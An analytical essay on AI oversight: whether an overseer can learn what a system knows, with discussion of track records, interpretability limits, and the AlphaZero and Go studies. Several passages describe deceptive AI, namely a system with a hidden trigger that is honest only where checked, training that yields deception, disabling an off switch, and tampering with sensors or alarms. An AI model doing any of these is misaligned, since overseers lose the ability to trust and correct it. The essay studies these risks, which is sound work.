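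An overseer dominates a system only if our trust in the overseer would survive our learning any simple, finite piece of information about what it and the system believe. If further study of their beliefs would reveal a trick the overseer had missed, the overseer was never universal from our point of view, even if the trick is too subtle for us to see now.

Step 2 is more fragile because it assumes that the system keeps choosing whatever the overseer would reward, even in situations unlike those in training. Suppose a system has learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. This never happens in training, so the overseer sees only good behaviour. Knowing everything the system currently knows may not help, because the system can hardly be said to "know" that it will turn on its users later. Christiano thinks such cases require a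 separate search for conditions under which the system would behave unacceptably. That search also involves looking inside the system.

Nobody has built a universal overseer, and running one would take a lot of resources. Christiano considers that acceptable if the overseer doesn't have to judge every action. If judging an action takes ten times the resources of producing one, the overseer should judge fewer than one action in ten.

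### Why a good track record is not enough

Most people trust a calculator or a weather forecast because it has usually been right, and Christiano likewise allows a universal reasoner to rely on methods that work. If a process has produced thousands of true statements, that is evidence that its statements are generally true, and the overseer can use this generalization when the process produces a new one.

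The difficulty is that another claim fits the record equally well. Compare two hypotheses:

- H₁: P's statements are true.
- H₂: P's statements are true only where the overseer can check them.

Hypotheses H₁ and H₂ both predict that every statement the overseer checks will be true. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂), is therefore 1, so even a million correct answers would not change the odds between them.

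So the overseer has to rely on what was plausible beforehand. Christiano thinks the overseer can trust P on new questions as long as H₁ had a higher prior probability than H₂. Dai objected that H₂ could still have a probability of almost 50%. This seemed unsafe to him, especially in a scheme that depends on many such judgements, and he asked whether the probability shouldn't be negligible.

Christiano replied by asking where the 50% came from. That figure is a worst case. If H₁ starts out nine times as plausible as H₂, and these are the only possibilities, H₂ has a probability of 10%, which is still uncomfortably high. If a scheme relies on ten such processes, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten are trustworthy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that chance to 99% would require H₂ to have a probability of about 0.1% for each process, and no amount of checking P's answers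 will lower it that far.

Christiano also argued that H₂ is probably not catastrophic in itself. A thermometer that is accurate at room temperature may give wrong readings in a furnace, but its errors serve no purpose. The catastrophic case is a process that is trying to achieve something and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its record could be as good as an honest process's until it has something to gain by lying. The difference between the two is inside P and never shows up in its answers, so an overseer that dominates P has to know about it.

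This is a good reply to the claim that H₂ is always dangerous, but it strengthens the case against relying on track records. An overseer cannot tell from the record whether P resembles the thermometer or the swindler, and only the thermometer is safe to use despite occasional errors.

The questioner from the online discussion pointed out that people can fool themselves in a similar way without any AI system. For example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several ways of protecting the network. One method happens to confuse the detector, so it reports no attack even when there is one. The person concludes that the method works and uses it more.

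Christiano argued that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they find them by luck or by running a very powerful search. He considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason the AI system is. Training a network is a search of this kind, and it keeps whatever scores well, including anything that confuses the detector.

### Would it be enough to look for harmful intent?

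If the swindler is the real danger, the overseer might ignore most of what the system knows and check only that it isn't trying to do harm. Christiano replied that the overseer still needs to know what facts the system knows.

An overseer needs to know what the system knows because a search for hostile plans won't catch every problem. A system may plagiarize a story only because doing so earned it high scores. An overseer who searches that system for hostile plans will find none and still won't know whether the story is original.

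One commenter described a more worrying case, in which training itself produces an attack on the overseer. The system might think about some unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The overseer then gives it a high reward, and training strengthens the habit. Because nothing in the system is planning an attack, the overseer can't discover the problem by looking for a plan.

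Another researcher replied that training should change a system slowly enough for the overseer to spot the problem early. The commenter was not convinced that future training methods would be so gradual, since people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end.

Training might turn a search for ways to deceive the overseer into a fixed table of responses. The finished system would then behave deceptively without having any beliefs about deception, so it would seem honest to an overseer who examined only the system. The overseer therefore has to be better informed than the entire training process.

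Good intentions also do not guarantee that a system will accept oversight. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a human supervising a machine, the machine can wait for the human's decision, act at once or turn itself off. The human and the machine have the same goal. If each has information the other lacks, the machine can have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. That incentive disappears if the human knows everything the machine knows, even if the human doesn't know everything about the situation.

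Looking for harmful intent is enough when people can tolerate and correct honest mistakes, so that only deliberate sabotage could cause lasting damage. This might be true of a system that sorts a company's old photographs. But the overseer must also be able to recognise sabotage without knowing the relevant facts, which is often impossible. For example, installing a software update is routine maintenance if the system believes the update is sound, but sabotage if it knows the update contains a back door. To tell which it is, the overseer has to find out what the system knows about the update.

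### Would it be enough to check results?

The overseer could also stop asking for reasons and judge actions by their results. Some results can be checked without knowing how the system reached them, such as the factors of 8051 and Alpöge's computer-checked proof.

Most results are harder to check. Christiano imagines using an AI system to protect him from attack and rewarding it whenever it looks as if no attack has happened. The system searches for actions that will lead him to conclude he is safe. Disabling whatever would have alerted him works as well as stopping the attackers, and may be easier. The same problem arises in the SmartVault, an imagined vault whose camera can keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it.

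For many everyday tasks, though, a few good measurements may be all the overseer needs. A system that runs a power plant, for example, might cheat by buying electricity and reselling it, or by hacking the meters. An overseer with reliable information about all the concrete, short-term outcomes that matter can catch such cheating without understanding how the system runs the plant. One reader objected that the system might also interfere with things outside the plant that nobody is measuring.

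Checking results works, then, if the measurements cover everything that matters, the system cannot tamper with them, and they arrive while people can still undo the damage. It works badly for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. Christiano doubts that reinforcement learning can handle a delay of 40 years, so the overseer has to reward such decisions according to what it expects to happen. Its forecast will be unreliable if the system knows something important that the overseer doesn't. Checking results is enough for the particle accelerator if the worst outcome is an expensive machine that doesn't work, because people can build it and see. But if a flaw in the design could do irreversible harm, they need to know, before they switch the machine on, whether the system is aware of one.

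## Could some of a system's knowledge be beyond any human's understanding?

Suppose an AI system has found a flaw in its own design for a particle accelerator and is willing to explain it in full. The explanation could still fail to reach the overseer for any of these reasons:

1. No human mind could grasp it. The flaw involves a concept that no amount of teaching would get across.
2. It is too long. Each step makes sense, but nobody could follow all the steps in a lifetime.
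3. It comes too late. People could understand the flaw after ten years of work, but the machine starts up in the spring.

A delay would help if people only need more time, and a shorter explanation or a larger team might help if the full explanation is too long for one person to follow. None of these would help with a concept that no human can understand. Writers on both sides often use evidence about one of these obstacles to draw conclusions about another.

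### Concepts that nobody could translate

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with the concepts a human understands. Some of the machine's concepts will be new to the human, who may be able to learn them with effort and a good teacher. Alien concepts are those the machine relies on that nobody could put into human terms.

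Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, as long as its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is limited to most of the important behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability because researchers in the field explain a network's behaviour through the concepts it computes with. If people can't understand most of those concepts, researchers will have little to report. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against even the weak form of the principle should make researchers reconsider what they are working on.

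They give no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the explanatory complexity class for others to define. If the class contains only the intelligences that humans can understand, the principle is trivially true, but if it contains every program a computer could run, the principle is very hard to believe.

Whether researchers need the principle also depends on their goal. Explaining most of a network requires at least the weak form, but checking whether a network is currently representing blueberries requires only a classifier that reads its activations. The classifier can work even if humans can't understand the rest of the network. An overseer who relies on such classifiers is still exposed to any danger that involves a concept nobody has a word for.

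### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained, which is a reason for optimism. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blog post about his ideas, quotes him as writing that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

The post derives this from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds, roughly, that one simple kind of idealised computer can perform any possible computation. If a computer program can emulate everything a physical object does, the only limits are memory and speed, and people can always add more of both. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage, apparently by Deutsch, that makes the same point about human minds. If a superior intelligence has only more speed and memory than we do, computers can make up the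 difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

Several participants in the discussion were unconvinced. One pointed out that the idealised computer has unlimited memory and accepts any program, while a human brain has limited memory and nobody can wipe it and load a new program. If a theory requires someone to hold more in mind at once than a brain can hold, that limit makes the theory impossible for humans to understand, rather than just harder.

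Another participant objected that computing something is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably calculate A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function far too large for anyone to write out, but they would still have no feel for the result and couldn't connect it to anything else they know. They accepted that a version of themselves with a gradually enlarged brain might understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it to them, just as they couldn't explain to their kindergarten self what group theory has to do with semiconductors.

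These objections considerably weaken Deutsch's argument. The Church-Turing thesis supports the claim that a person with enough paper could carry out any system's computation, but a clerk could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand without learning much about chess. Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that a human mind can represent any explanation in a form it can think with, which the thesis doesn't establish.

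A review on the website Fourmilab says humans could come to explain everything either by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the necessary tools, which might eventually include "intellectually transcendent" descendants. But it is a stretch to count the descendants' understanding as human understanding.

Even if Deutsch is right, he has refuted only the claim that there are concepts humans cannot understand even in principle. If understanding the flaw in the accelerator takes more memory and time than anyone has, an overseer will still not understand it before spring.

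### Evidence from physics

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, defends the opposite view. Physicists often need to recognise top quarks, unstable particles that quickly decay into others. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), Schwartz explains that the traditional method uses what physicists know about the decay, for instance by looking for signs of a particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions, with no physics built in, does significantly better.

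Researchers have tried to explain the network's performance by fitting formulas to its output or measuring how much each input matters. They hope that a few familiar quantities, combined in the right way, will do as well as the network. According to Schwartz, the network always outperforms the quantities they extract. He says this advantage is what makes the network powerful, and he expects it to grow.

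He also suggests that machines may use concepts more powerful than symmetry, which physicists value because it makes laws simpler for people to work with. "These concepts may never be understandable to human beings," he writes. He thinks expecting a machine to explain them to us is like expecting a person to teach calculus to a cat.

The top-quark case doesn't show that such concepts exist, because the network may owe its advantage to thousands of small corrections, each of which a physicist could understand. Suppose a few familiar quantities identify 90% of top quarks and the network identifies 95%. The extra 5 percentage points could come from one concept that no human can grasp or from 5,000 minor regularities that each add 0.001 points. Both would leave the same gap, but in the second case the obstacle to understanding would be the number of regularities.

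Schwartz also responds to the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, who argue that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a human. Schwartz says a Nobel laureate can explain an idea to a child only because their brains are practically the same on an evolutionary scale. He supports this by comparing the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM language model, and notes that language models had been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison suggests that machines will eventually hold more than a brain can, but it is little evidence of whether people could understand any particular thing a machine holds.

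People already have trouble understanding each other. In an online exchange about interpretability, one researcher doubted that they would ever really understand the concepts of Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. The researcher expected to learn only that one concept has something vaguely to do with another, which has something vaguely to do with axions, a hypothetical type of particle. Witten is human, so his concepts can't be beyond every human's understanding. But if following a system's reasoning took Witten's talent and decades of training, very few people could oversee it, and perhaps none of them could do so in time.

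Yampolskiy combines several of these obstacles. He argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence, that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. A system would often have to choose between an accurate explanation that is too complicated and a simple one that is wrong. Most of this difficulty comes from the length of the explanation and would arise even if every concept in it were familiar.

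### Does the subject limit how strange the knowledge can be?

A contributor to another online discussion proposed that the answer depends on the subject, because some subjects limit how complicated a good solution can be. A superhuman chess program still plays chess, so people who watch its games can mostly see what it is doing, even when its style is unfamiliar. City planning may be similar, because cities exist for human residents, and a plan would be bad if no resident could find their way around the city.

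Other subjects may have no such bound. A superintelligent composer might write brilliantly structured music that sounds like static to every human listener. The contributor wasn't sure such achievements are possible, and worried more about areas such as manipulating people or reversing ageing, where a machine might reliably find solutions that no human could follow.

Even in chess, some knowledge may be beyond human understanding. Computers have worked out every possible continuation of many positions with only a few pieces left, and the resulting databases include forced wins that take 50 moves. In these wins, no idea such as a knight fork explains why each move is right. Each move is right because every alternative is worse, and a person would have to check all the alternatives to see this.

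Such a win is probably inexplicable to any intelligence, however advanced, just as the billionth digit of π has no explanation beyond the calculation that produces it. The database holds only the answer, with no explanation that humans are failing to grasp, so it is a poor example of an alien concept. As the contributor pointed out, trying every possibility is infeasible in subjects much larger than a chess endgame, so a machine would need general ideas to guide its search, and people have at least some chance of learning those.

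The reply's other, more troubling point is that chess is always played in a particular implementation. A program running on a real computer might win by making strange moves that trigger a software bug and end the game at once. The rules of chess limit what a system needs to know only if the system can't act outside them, and most tasks people want to give advanced AI have no such rules.

People can sometimes find out that a pattern exists without being able to perceive it. If other programs can predict or compress the composer's static, for example, it has structure. Similarly, when researchers erase certain patterns that people can't see in images, image-recognition networks perform worse, which shows that the patterns are real. An overseer can use similar tests to discover that a system knows something, even if nobody can say what it is.

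### When the explanation is too long

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem in 20 million lines of code that a computer can check. Someone who studied one line a minute for eight hours every day would need 114 years to finish, even if every line were easy for a trained mathematician.

Is there always a shorter explanation? Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an exact one can't be much simpler than the system it explains. He measures complexity by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as the system f on every input. An explanation is another function, g, that imitates f. The complexity gap theorem states that

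if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on f or g. The proof takes two lines. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This nearly restates the definition, but a counting argument also shows that most functions have no short exact explanation. Suppose a system answers yes or no after reading ten yes-or-no facts. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems. There are only 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, so these programs can exactly match fewer than one in 8 million of the systems, even though listing all of a system's answers takes only 1,024 bits.

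A randomly chosen system almost certainly has no short explanation, even one allowed to be wrong on a quarter of inputs. A given program will agree with such a system on about half the inputs. By a standard inequality, the probability that it agrees on three-quarters or more is at most e⁻¹²⁸. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so the chance that any of them does this well is below one in 10²⁵.

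Rao states a general version of this result for programs almost as long as the full list of answers, but that version can't be right. For a large list, a program could store the correct answers for slightly more than half the inputs and, for all the rest, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would then be wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs. His proof works only for programs up to about 18% of the length of the list.

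The counting argument shows that most conceivable systems have no short explanation. Its more important limitation is that training doesn't pick useful networks at random from those systems. A network can handle new cases only because its training data contain regularities, and each regularity allows a shorter description.

Rao also considers systems whose output changes gradually with their inputs. One way to describe such a system is to divide the range of each input into, say, ten parts and record one output for each combination. Two inputs give 100 combinations, but ten inputs give 10 billion. This method works for any gradual function, but some functions have much shorter descriptions, such as the average of ten numbers, which can be explained in one line.

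Program length is a strange measure of how hard something is to understand. For example, if a Go program learns only by playing against itself and its training is repeatable, the rules of Go, the training code and the initial random numbers determine every weight in the finished network. Together these could form quite a short program that describes the network exactly, and the complexity gap theorem would then allow a short exact explanation. But someone who read that description would not know why the network prefers one move to another, and would have to repeat the whole training run to find out what it would do.

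### What a good system's explanation has to contain

A more recent theorem connects the length of an explanation to how well the system performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four things can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the system does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. They don't try to define "interpret". They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be reasonably short. Their inequality is

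−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

- Q(y|x) is the probability the system gives to the answer y when it receives the question x. The first term measures, in bits, how much the true answer surprises the system, so it is small for a good system.
- |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x, and L is the number of bits per character.
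- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.
- c is a constant that is the same for every system.

This holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer, and then needs only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to pick out the true one. The explanation and these extra bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program, apart from small corrections.

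Suppose the true answer is 1,000 characters long, with 7 bits per character. A program can always just print the answer, so C(y|x) is at most about 7,000 bits. Assume the answer has no pattern that a shorter program could exploit, so C(y|x) is that high. If the answer surprises the system by 2,000 bits, the explanation must contain roughly 5,000 bits, or about 700 characters, which is a long paragraph. For a single question, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer.

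The length requirement becomes serious when one explanation has to cover many questions. A million such answers could raise the minimum to 700 million characters, but only if they share no pattern that a program could use to shorten the explanation. Nobody can check this, because there is no general method for calculating the length of the shortest program. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that real tasks are complex in this sense, which they find plausible because no one managed to generate good text before large language models.

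The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible, but the theorem doesn't establish how long such a partial explanation has to be. The paper leaves that question, and the role of computing time, to future research.

### Is an explanation useless if it is sometimes wrong?

Engineers design bridges with Newton's laws of motion, which give wrong results near the speed of light. The errors do no harm because engineers know where to expect them and no bridge moves that fast. The complexity gap theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation makes at least one mistake somewhere, so it doesn't show that the explanation is useless.

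Rao distinguishes between an explanation's average error and its worst error. For example, a few rules about fever and chest pain might be offered as an explanation of how a hospital system decides which patients to admit. If the rules match the system's decision for 990 of 1,000 patients, and each mismatch counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.01 and the worst error is 1.

A manager can use these rules to decide how many beds to prepare, but a doctor can't use them to check whether the system ever sends home someone with a heart attack, because the dangerous cases may all be among the ten exceptions. If the rules are known to be reliable for patients under 40, the doctor can use them for those patients and examine everyone else's case separately. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only needs to be accurate in a limited region like this.

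Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, a system behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. An explanation that omits this trigger is correct for practically every input, so its average error is almost zero, but it is useless to an overseer who wants to know whether the system is safe. When a system may behave harmfully in rare cases, a high rate of agreement between the explanation and the system's behavior is little reassurance, and the overseer has to look for the particular facts that would make an action harmful.

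### Ramanujan and the cost of catching up

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a puzzle that a friend gave Srinivasa Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved it for streets of every length. When his friend asked how he did it, he said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, that he asked himself which one, and that the answer came to him.

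Other people can work out why this is right. Setting the two totals equal gives 2x² = n² + n, which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

So (2n + 1)/(2x) must be extremely close to √2. The standard way to find such fractions is to write √2 as the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) and cut it off after more and more steps. This gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. The one in the right range is 577/408, so n = 288 and x = 204.

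A patient student can follow all of this, so the knowledge itself is within human reach, but only Ramanujan could see it instantly. Zhu doubts that HCH could recreate that ability by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, so he worries that an AI theorem-prover that thinks like Ramanujan would know more than HCH.

HCH can check any proofs the prover supplies. It is harder for HCH to evaluate the prover's 95% confidence in a statement nobody has proved yet, because that confidence may be well founded but there is no proof to check. To match the prover's judgement, HCH would need to know why the prover's hunches tend to be right. Dai thinks this might require a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. HCH would also have to work out how the prover uses an approximation of that theory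 to guide its search.

Dai has no objection in principle to HCH succeeding at this, but he doubts that reverse engineering would take a manageable amount of computation. Suppose again that the number of steps needed to understand a computation grows with the square of its size, and that the prover and HCH both perform a million steps per second. HCH would need about 12 days to understand one second of the prover's work, and about 400,000 years to understand an hour of it. Dai thinks the number of steps could grow even faster.

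Ramanujan's work shows how long it can take to understand a result. He recorded nearly 3,900 results in a short life, and as late as 2011 and 2012, nearly a century later, researchers were finding that his passing remarks about "simple properties" and "similar outputs" were deep results in number theory. An overseer who has to approve an action usually can't wait as long as mathematicians can.

### A method that works for no reason anyone can follow

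Christiano believes there may be many kinds of reasoning that work well but are alien to people. He gives an example in *Towards formalizing universality*. Imagine that a search through possible programs turns up one that predicts whether the stock market will rise. The program considers a long list of statements X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which is either true (1) or false (0). X₀ is the statement that the market will rise today. The program fills in a table of numbers A, in which the entry A(i, j) is supposed to be the probability that Xᵢ and Xⱼ are both true. It requires the table to obey certain rules:

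- If Xᵢ is known to be true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j), because "both are true" now means the same as "Xⱼ is true".
- If Xᵢ and Xⱼ together imply Xₖ, then A(i, j) can't be greater than A(i, k).
- For any numbers a, b and so on, the table must imply that the average value of (aX₁ + bX₂ + …)² is not negative.

Many tables satisfy all the rules. The program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries with a standard formula. It then reports A(0, 0) as the probability that the market will rise.

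A tiny case shows that this isn't as arbitrary as it sounds. Let X₁ be a statement already known to be true, and let X₂ be the statement that the central bank will cut interest rates today. Assume that a cut always makes the market rise. Write p for the probability of a rise and r for the probability of a cut. The determinant works out to

r(p − r)(1 − p).

The three factors are the probabilities of a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. They add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. The program therefore reports p = 2/3, which gives equal probability to the three remaining possibilities, as a person with no other information might.

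With 1,000 statements, the table contains about 500,000 different entries and can't be read in such a simple way. Christiano says he can give a kind of argument for why the entries should tend to be accurate. But finding such an argument is a separate task from finding the program, and may be much harder. A version that people could follow may also be far longer than the program. He doesn't expect every good method to have a clean argument in its favour.

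An overseer in this position has to rely on the program's record. Its market forecasts are easy to check, because anyone can compare them with what the market did. The other entries are harder to assess. One row might represent a major bank being secretly insolvent, but no label in the program identifies it, and the overseer can't check the bank's books.

Christiano suggests that the overseer could search for a way to match rows to statements about the world. A proposed match gains support if it explains things the overseer already knows, such as the fact that two particular rows always obey the rule for a rate cut and a market rise. A similar problem arises with a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but someone has to work out which atoms are Alice.

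Suppose the overseer has found a promising match. One hypothesis is that the program makes good forecasts and its table happens to fit the match. Another is that the world tends to resemble the table with the largest determinant. The second hypothesis may be simpler overall because it explains both the good forecasts and the fit. If the overseer accepts it, they also have a reason to believe the row about the bank, even though they still can't say why the world should resemble that table.

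Christiano calls this discussion speculative, and no one has shown that such a search would be practical. A good track record on market forecasts also can't rule out a program that is accurate only where people can check it, since that program would make the same forecasts. The match between rows and statements gives the overseer some extra evidence, because it depends on the program's internal workings as well as its answers. Christiano is more hopeful about a system that deliberately designs a new method of reasoning, because an overseer who understands the designer can learn why it expected the method to work, whereas a method that training found by trial and error has no designer.

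## Have people managed to learn what superhuman systems know?

Chess is a good test because programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, and a player who has learned something from a program should choose better moves. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, is especially useful because it learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

### How much AlphaZero shares with human players

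Researchers first looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players already use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), they tried to predict each concept from the network's activations and succeeded with many, although nothing in the training rewarded human-like play. They also sorted the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, and people could interpret some of those patterns.

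A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero therefore already knows some of the concepts it uses. But searching for concepts that people have named can't reveal the ones that AlphaZero uses and people don't know.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) later examined a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The results suggest that the overlap may shrink in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. If a concept is present in half the positions, guessing would achieve 50%.

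Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations, but a network close to choosing its move may simply no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre. The low accuracy shows that the familiar concepts have become hard to read, not that people can't understand whatever replaced them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts instead of starting with concepts people already had words for. They discarded the concepts that were already familiar or impossible to teach, and tried to teach the rest to four grandmasters.

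They represented a concept as a direction among the activations. When AlphaZero looks at a position, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, z. A concept is another list of the same length, v, and the score

v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

To find v, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They searched for a v that gave the preferred line the higher score while using as few of the activations as possible. They didn't need to know in advance what those activations represented. Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are (3, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) in a rejected one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) uses only the first activation and gives the preferred line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1.

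This procedure produces many candidates, and some of them may be accidents of the particular positions used. Two filters reduced the list:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept and trained it on positions where the concept was prominent. If it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind, the concept was teachable, at least to a machine.
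- **Novelty.** They broke down the activations from AlphaZero's own games into basic patterns, and did the same for human games. A concept counted as novel if they could rebuild it more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the same number of human ones.

"Novel" here means unusual compared with recorded human games, so a trainer may have known the idea for years even though it was rarely played.

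The grandmasters worked through chess puzzles in three phases. First they tried to solve puzzles without help. Then they studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, and all four did better in the last phase than in the first.

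| Player | Before | After | Puzzles this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

The last column is an inference. Dividing 36 puzzles equally among three phases gives 12 per phase, and dividing 48 gives 16. The percentages fit those numbers exactly.

### What four players can show

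Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). That is a large improvement for lifelong players, but it rests on very few answers. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. Without the first player, who began at zero, the total goes from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, a difference that could easily be luck. And if each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

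The gain has other possible explanations. The puzzles in the last phase were new, so the players couldn't simply have memorised the answers, but those puzzles may have happened to be easier. The players may have become used to the format. They may also have learned something general about the moves AlphaZero tends to choose, for instance that it often plays a quiet move where a human would attack, without learning any of the specific concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations.

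The grandmasters also saw only concepts that a weaker program had learned, so the experiment provides little evidence about the concepts it failed to learn. Some of those were probably meaningless. Others may have been real but hard to teach, as someone who believes in untranslatable knowledge would expect.

Even so, this result is better evidence than any argument about what minds can do in principle. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, presents the work as a complete example of finding knowledge unique to a machine and teaching it to human experts. If the result holds up in a larger sample, a short period of study is enough for the best human players to learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows.

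The players saw examples of each concept but no definitions, and worked out for themselves what the examples had in common, much as the weaker version of AlphaZero did. So a player may now find the right move more often and still be unable to state the idea behind it. That ability is useful in chess, but it would be less useful to an overseer, who needs to know which facts make an action good or bad and may have to explain them to someone else.

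### Did Go players learn ideas or copy moves?

Professional Go provides a far larger sample, though not a controlled experiment. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Within a few years, professionals could study with superhuman programs at home.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that had not occurred in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became better on average.

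A move can be new to the record of human games and still come straight from a program. A professional who explored an opening with an AI system one evening may play its recommendation the next day, and the move will appear in the database as an innovation. The new moves therefore don't prove that players had understood something and were now thinking for themselves.

The best evidence of understanding would come from moves played after the game has gone beyond anything either player could have prepared. Go games diverge quickly, so a player who had only memorised sequences should soon play no better than before, while one who had grasped a general idea, such as when to invade the corner early, should keep some of the advantage. Even this would not fully distinguish understanding from memorisation, because a player can pick up a reliable habit from thousands of examples without knowing why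 it works.

Whether a player understands a move or only copies it hardly matters for winning, but it matters a lot when the program is wrong or when the situation differs from the ones in which its advice was good. A player who knows that a move works because it threatens a particular group of stones can see when the threat has disappeared, while one who has only noticed that programs often play the move will keep playing it.

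### Does knowledge have to be readable to be useful?

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) thinks science may become like chess. He writes that top grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation because they study with engines, yet the engines often play in ways that nobody fully understands, and people trust them anyway. He asks what will happen if AI systems produce scientific results that nobody fully understands.

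Carter worries more about understanding a model's results than about understanding the network itself. Researchers might be able to trace every step inside a model and still not know what to do with its discovery, because it uses concepts that don't correspond to theirs or because the model wrote it for other AI systems to read. Carter concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", because people run the laboratories, hospitals and regulators that a discovery has to pass through to become a drug, a material or a policy.

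His own example of metformin suggests that this is too strong. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over more than 70 years, and researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors can prescribe it because they know what it is, what it does to blood sugar and whom it might harm. They learned these things from animal studies and clinical trials, which don't require a theory of the mechanism.

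Carter answers that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine through chemical purification to the trials, and that AI-generated science may have no such history. But a trial would work the same way on a molecule that a machine had proposed for reasons nobody could follow. People need to understand the claim, such as that a substance at a given dose lowers blood sugar in certain patients, but they can do without the reasoning behind it if they have their own way of checking the claim.

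Mathematicians accept Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement being proved is short and familiar, and independent programs can check the rest. Anyone whose theorem assumes the hypothesis can now drop that assumption without reading the code.

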